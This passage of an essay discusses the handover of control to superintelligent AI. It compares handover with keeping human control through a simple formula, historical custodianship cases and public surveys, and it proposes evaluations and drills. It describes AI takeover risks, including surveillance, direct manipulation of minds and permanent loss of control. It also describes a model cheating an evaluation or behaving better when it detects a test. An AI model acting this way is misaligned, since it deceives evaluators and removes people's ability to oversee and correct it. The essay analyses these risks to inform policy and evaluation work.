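Amodei's rivals have publicly taken the other side. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman also have a commercial reason to make Anthropic look alarming. Amodei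 accused unnamed competitors of engaging in "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" without changing much about what they were building.

Mowshowitz thinks that none of them has a plan. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who hopes that people could use monitoring to stay in control of aligned AIs, which would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path will not lead there. His approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

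AI Futures' *AI 2040* contains a much more detailed plan, in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The group warns that without such a deal, even companies that aligned their AIs would leave a tiny number of people in command of the world's only superintelligences. Human dictatorship is therefore another alternative to handover, and possibly a worse one. But Teslo treats *AI 2040* as the most concrete account of a handover anyone has written, so delaying superintelligence does not by itself decide who ends up in charge.

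A rough comparison helps to locate the disagreement. Let extinction score 0 and lasting human control score 1, and let *u* be the score for a comfortable life under a benevolent AI. Let *m* be the chance that an AI people believe to be benevolent turns out not to be, and *k* the chance that people who try to keep control succeed. If every failure ends in extinction, handing over is the better bet when

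(1 − *m*)*u* > *k*

If *k* is 0.9, handover is the better choice only if *u* is above 0.9, even when the AI is certain to be benevolent. If *k* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.1, handover is better once *u* is above about 0.56. The resigned employee puts *k* near zero, which makes handover better for almost any *u*. Zhou puts *u* very low. Alexander's condition is that people first satisfy themselves about the AI, which assumes that they can make *m* small. Teslo doubts that they can.

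The formula leaves out timing, and timing favours caution. People who keep control this year can still hand it over next year, but they can't reverse a lasting handover. That is a reason to wait unless waiting is very dangerous.

### What the public wants

Most Americans seem to give *u* a low score. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as success. About 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. With a sample that size, chance would usually move a figure by only about two points. The survey also found that 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI, which is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to keep the peace by letting AIs own property.

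People also worry about survival. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to it. Percentages like these don't measure how much people would give up to keep control, just as a hen's free choice of peat over sand doesn't show whether she would push a heavy door to reach the peat. Few respondents have probably thought for long about life under a superintelligence.

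Even so, the survey raises a problem for Alexander's godlike AI. If it gave weight to what people ask for, it would have to consider that most of them might ask it not to rule. It could overrule them for their own good, which would make it a paternalist, or it could decline to rule and offer advice instead.

### What a benevolent AI would change

Much of the historical evidence would not apply to a fully benevolent AI. The Blackfeet starved because Congress barely cared about them, and French psychiatric patients starved because the government put other people first. An AI that cared a great deal and could easily feed everyone would have neither reason to let people starve. No past custodian combined complete benevolence with almost unlimited means, so no historical case can show what life under such an AI would be like.

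The cases are more useful for understanding how people would come to believe they had such an AI. Many sincere friends of Native nations were sure allotment would help them, but the nations lost most of their land as a result. In *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court simply presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. In both cases, the people whose approval was needed would not bear the results if they were wrong. A few hundred researchers at an AI company would be in a similar position if they certified an AI for everyone else, although they would have to live under it too.

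Tribes that took over federal programmes after 1975 could return them if things went badly, so they could try self-rule without risking everything. A handover treaty could similarly let people take power back, but they would need the skill and strength to do so, and both would fade with disuse. The Kiowa and Comanche had a treaty clause requiring their consent, but it did not protect them.

### Who chose the examples?

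James Miller's January 2026 catalogue of historical precedents includes Cortés and the Aztecs, the European division of Africa and the rabbits that overran Australia. Miller chose cases to illustrate danger, so they can't show how often such danger leads to disaster. Suppose a much stronger party has gained control of a weaker one 1,000 times, and a writer lists 20 cases that ended in disaster. The writer could list the same 20 whether 100 of the 1,000 ended that way or 900 did.

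In some of Miller's cases, most of the people who lost control did not fare badly. He includes Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew because no coalition of rivals could match them, and China and Singapore became far richer and healthier under their leadership. Deng's government also shot protesters in Beijing in 1989, so losing a say mattered a great deal to the people who asked for one. Both men needed their people's work, so their cases don't tell us how an AI that needs nobody would treat people. But they illustrate why a threat model should treat loss of control and loss of welfare as separate harms.

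A fair sample of dependent populations would be hard to assemble. A famine leaves inspectors' reports, lawsuits and graves, while a decently run orphanage may leave only account books, so the cases historians find are likely to be crueler than average. On the other hand, a population that vanished completely may have left no record, which would bias the sample the other way.

The colonial comparison can also lead to quite different conclusions. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, finds disturbing echoes of imperialism in how people exploit AI systems. At present people are the custodians, because they control the systems' electricity, memory and continued existence. Degroot concludes that humanity should also align itself with the needs of machines. Whether or not that is right, we can't tell from the history of empire which side will be stronger in 2050.

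### How an AI differs from past custodians

Even a perfectly fair sample would mislead in places, because an AI would differ from every custodian so far. Several of the differences favour people. An AI that ran most of the economy would be enormously rich, whereas the House of Representatives in 1884 was arguing over $138,000 for food. It would not need to eat, so it would not compete with people for food as soldiers and workers did with asylum patients, though it would compete for land and power. It would carry no germs and could probably cure measles and syphilis, which spread through the homes where the British fed the Great Andamanese. Settlers did not learn to talk from the Blackfeet, but an AI would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers would have tried to make it kind.

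An AI that ran its own machines would be worse for people than past custodians in one respect, because it would have no human staff to disobey it. Past custodians had to work through staff, who sometimes disobeyed. A nurse tried to give a slice of bread to a patient whom Hermann Pfannmüller was starving. Michael Wilkins, a doctor, kept his key to Willowbrook and let a television crew in. Army officers wrote to Washington about hungry Blackfeet.

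An AI would have much finer control over surviving humans than the US government had over Native Americans. Indian agents could not watch every camp, but an AI with enough cameras and sensors might detect every gathering and identify its purpose. It might also be able to change people's minds directly, whereas the Indian boarding schools used much cruder methods and often failed.

The differences that favour people mostly protect them from hunger, disease and careless officials. The other differences would make it easier to steer people toward a target, alter them, or stop them from ever regaining control. Outcomes should therefore look less like the starvation on the Blackfeet reservation in 1884, and more like captivity in a well-run zoo, than they do in the historical record. A forecaster who counted only deaths would record this as an improvement and miss the greater risk of manipulation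 and permanent loss of control.

### What to measure besides survival

Forecasters could replace the question of whether AI will kill everyone with several questions about a fixed date, such as 2060. They could ask what share of the people alive at a takeover would still be living, whether the survivors could go outdoors, travel and have children, and whether an AI had changed people's values without their agreement. They could also ask whether people could remove the system in charge if most of them wanted to. That last question needs a test that outsiders can check, such as whether people had replaced a major AI system, or overruled it on something important, in the previous five years.

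Evaluators already test AI models for dangerous abilities and deception. They could also try to measure how much a model gives up for people's welfare (*a* in the formula used for earlier cases) and for their wishes (*b*). For example, an evaluator could put a model in charge of a simulated town and vary whether the residents produce anything it needs. If the model keeps spending on residents it doesn't need after a budget cut, *a* is probably positive. If it grants requests it thinks are unwise, *b* is probably positive too. Evaluators could get some idea of how large *a* and *b* are by gradually increasing how much the model must give up, much as researchers test how strongly hens want something by making the door to it heavier.

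The evaluator could then offer the model an easy way to cheat. The model might raise the town's satisfaction score by lowering residents' expectations, or by surveying only the contented ones. The residents could also vote to take back control when the model predicts they will do worse without it. A model that detects the test may behave better than usual, so evaluators would need to compare the results with records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

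Policymakers need to know how dependent people have become on AI. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation group Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how much of the relevant work at AI companies is automated. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September. Because that figure doesn't show who makes the decisions, a regulator would also want to know how often people reject Claude's code and how long the company could operate without the model.

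Governments could ask the same about hospitals, farms and power grids, and run drills with the AI systems switched off. A legal right to take back control can outlast the ability to use it. If a society lost 10 percent a year of the people who could run its power grid by hand, then after 20 years it would have

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent of them left, with every law about human oversight still in force. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this. Castro quotes his worry that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

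Limiting how clever AI becomes relative to people, as OpenAI proposes, would not prevent people from becoming dependent on it. Indian agents and asylum directors were no cleverer than the people in their charge, who depended on them because they controlled the food, the doors and the permits to leave. Governments would therefore also have to limit how much of a society's food, power and force any AI system controls.
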